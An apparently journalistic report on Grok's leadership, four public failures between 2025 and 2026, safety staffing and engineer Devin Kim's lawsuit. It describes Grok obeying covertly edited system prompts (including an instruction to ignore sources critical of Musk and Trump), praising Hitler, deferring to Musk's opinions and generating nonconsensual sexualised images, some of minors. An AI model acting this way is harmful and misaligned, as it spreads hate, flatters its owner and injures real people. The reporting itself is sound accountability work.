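Much deeper cuts came in November. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that SpaceX's AI unit had laid off most of the Imagine team within a week, around 60 people according to people familiar with the situation. It is unclear whether Jia and Zhu kept their jobs or who runs the remaining team. Their April appointments are therefore poor evidence of who led Imagine in December, though the product still existed.

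**Companions.** Neither xAI nor SpaceX has publicly named a head of Companions. The characters are part of the Grok app, so Milich and Ginsberg probably became responsible for them in April, but Business Insider's list of their products did not mention Companions separately. Musk's frustration at how quickly users lost interest shows that he followed the product himself, but not who designs the characters or decides how they may talk to users.

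## What Grok's leaders said and did after its public failures

Grok failed badly in public four times between February 2025 and January 2026. A named engineer explained the first failure. xAI gave its official account of the next two in unsigned statements, and Musk's comments were the most prominent response to the fourth.

### February 2025: shielding Musk and Trump

A few days after xAI released Grok 3, users on X found a new instruction in the chatbot's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and a setting that displayed its reasoning revealed the instruction, according to Reason (2025).

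Babuschkin, then head of engineering, responded on X on Sunday 23 February. He said an employee had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He did not name the employee, but described them as a former OpenAI worker who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote, "Elon was not involved at any point." xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

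The week before, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched it.

As head of engineering, Babuschkin was well placed to find out who had edited the prompt, and no public evidence contradicts his statement that Musk was not involved. His claim that the system was "working as it should" because users could read the prompts is harder to accept. Users caught the line, not xAI's staff, and by his own account one employee had been able to change Grok's instructions without approval. Another unapproved change to the instructions followed less than three months later.

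### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. The phrase refers to the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a planned extermination.

xAI responded with an unsigned statement, which The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dated to 16 May. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that someone had made to the system prompt early on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the words of the statement IT-Online quoted, and broke xAI's policies.

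xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI already had a review process, which whoever made the edit had got around.

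That week, Grok also cast doubt on the established figure of about six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported that xAI blamed the same edit, but The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

The stated cause is plausible because a planted instruction would explain why Grok kept raising one topic in unrelated conversations. But xAI never said who had planted it. Musk has often spoken about the treatment of white farmers in South Africa, where he grew up. Gonzales, an editor at the technology site eWeek, noted that Musk had not commented publicly on the episode. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discussed the edit alongside February's and long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with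 Grok for political reasons. Both edits pushed Grok towards answers that suited Musk, which is a reason for suspicion but does not show that he ordered either.

xAI did publish the prompts. The other promised safeguards did not prevent a worse failure eight weeks later.

### July 2025: praise for Hitler

Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had "significantly improved" Grok, and told users they would notice a difference. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quoted xAI's later account that an update to the code behind the X chatbot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update ran for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

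On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were prone to spreading hate online, according to an AFP report carried by Israel National News. By about 6 p.m. Pacific time, Grok's account had posted a statement that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". The statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), also said that xAI had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted. X temporarily suspended the account.

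In his first explanation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, before publishing a technical account of what had gone wrong.

That account came late on Friday 11 July in an unsigned post on Grok's own X account. The company apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quoted its explanation that this code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explained that an outdated instruction in the system prompt had led the chatbot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

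xAI maintained that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model, according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It removed the old code and said it had reworked the whole system to prevent further abuse.

On 13 July, Musk posted that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense and little in between. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduced the post. If he meant it as a comment on Grok, he was pointing to its training text, which the company had just ruled out as the cause.

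Musk's first comment and the company's account place the fault differently, but both can be true, since a chatbot told to mirror other people's posts would be easy to manipulate. The company's account is better because it explains the timing. Users had always been able to provoke Grok, while the update was new, though this timeline comes from xAI itself.

Devin Kim, an engineer xAI dismissed that September, gives a different account in a lawsuit against the company. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that the replies resulted from clumsy instructions meant to counter a perceived bias in the Grok 4 models. Kim says he had warned that Grok favoured some racial groups over others, and that xAI added instructions instead of fixing the model.

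Kim and the company agree that bad instructions set off the replies, but they disagree about why the instructions were there and whether the model itself was sound. Kim does not explain which model was running the X chatbot at the time, which weakens his account because xAI released Grok 4 the day after the replies.

Later events give some support to Kim's view that the trouble had causes beyond one old instruction. Within a week of Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about the Middle East, even when the questions did not mention him. In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, Grok ranked Musk as "the world's top human". Neither episode involved hate speech, so neither disproves xAI's account of 8 July.

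### Sexualised images from December 2025

In late December 2025, Grok began producing sexualised images of real people on a large scale without their consent. Most were women and girls, and some were children. Grok posted many of the images publicly on X. Similar cases had surfaced in May, so xAI had seven months' warning.

An analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January found that about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A separate analysis, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, estimated that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour.

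Musk at first treated the trend as a joke, writing on 2 January that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a Grok image of a toaster in a bikini. An X spokesperson said that the platform removed illegal material and that people who used Grok to make it would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. xAI's automated reply to journalists was "Legacy Media Lies". When Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused his government of looking for "any excuse for censorship".

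On 14 January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." His statement was limited to nudity and to what he knew. A week earlier, Wired had reported on about 800 items that AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, had recovered from Grok's website and app. Almost a tenth showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual situations. By early March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into Grok images, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

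The company restricted image-making in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's X account stopped posting images for users without a paid subscription | All users could still alter images with X's editing feature and on Grok's own website and app |
| 14 January | xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok show real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users, and users of the website and app, could still do so |
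| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use Imagine on Grok's website and app | Subscribers kept access, and people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June |

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company had promised or made safety changes. Regulators in Britain, Ireland and California opened investigations, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image tools had broken Canadian privacy law.

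Several people have sued. KQED described court records in which a woman alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. The images were not shared on X, so limits on what Grok posts there would not have protected her. Since November 2024, X has directed users to bring lawsuits against it in northern Texas, a district that does not include its headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called this "a form of judge shopping".

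The company had blamed earlier failures on a rogue employee or old code, but it gave no technical explanation for this one, and X's statement put the responsibility on users. Users did ask for the images, but the company had built the tool and decided what it would refuse. The restrictions it added in January showed that it could have refused more.

### Who has been responsible for safety

Ba's job included safety. Hendrycks, the company's outside adviser, was still working on safety projects there in September 2025, according to Kim. Kim also names Alex Pan as a member of the safety team. Kim alleges that most of the team left after his dismissal, but does not say who left or when.

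Ba left in February 2026, around the time former employees complained to The Verge about Grok's lack of safety standards. Neither xAI nor SpaceX has publicly named anyone to succeed Ba on safety. None of the leaders Nicolls appointed in April is known to have safety as a main duty. It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises the company.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, alleging that the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Most of the allegations concern Ba, but he is not a defendant.

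Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He says he built Starfleet Academy, the software the human data team used to collect training examples and evaluate models. In December 2024 he became head of research tools and began reporting to Ba.

That month, Kim alleges, he complained to Ba and Hendrycks that safety work had too few people and too little support. He later warned that Grok could give usable guidance on bombs or biological weapons, and proposed stronger tests and training it to refuse requests for such guidance. He alleges that Ba answered such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless" and had earlier told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". He also accuses Ba of misrepresenting a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European Union rules required, until Musk intervened.

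Kim describes Musk much more kindly. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. On 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on a study that Kim and Hendrycks were conducting of racial and political bias in Grok. Kim says Musk told him that Ba could not name a single rubric (a scoring guide) that xAI used to evaluate its models.

Ba dismissed Kim three days later, telling him that the safety project was "not working out", according to the complaint. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim had been due to present his findings to the company's leaders that week. After the dismissal, he wrote to Musk asking for his job back and received no answer. He also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop him from receiving shares he had been promised.

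These remain allegations. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on them, and the company does not appear to have replied publicly.

Kim's account can be checked because he gives dates and names people who could confirm or deny it, including Musk. But he has a financial interest in winning, and he filed three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, when the company had the most reason to avoid bad publicity. His most important witness, Hendrycks, is not independent either, because he directs the Center for AI Safety, which announced Kim as its new president the week before the filing.

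Kim presents the sexualised images as proof that he was right. They fit his complaint about resources, which he made just after xAI released its own image model, but most of his other warnings were about weapons and racial bias.

### Safety since Grok 4.7

SpaceX's AI unit announced safety changes with Grok 4.7 in September 2026. SpaceX has also agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House announced this deadline on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline follows from voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to the same terms. Some of them already had safety teams, so SpaceX's agreement is not evidence that it lacked one. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls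 are due by 31 January 2027.
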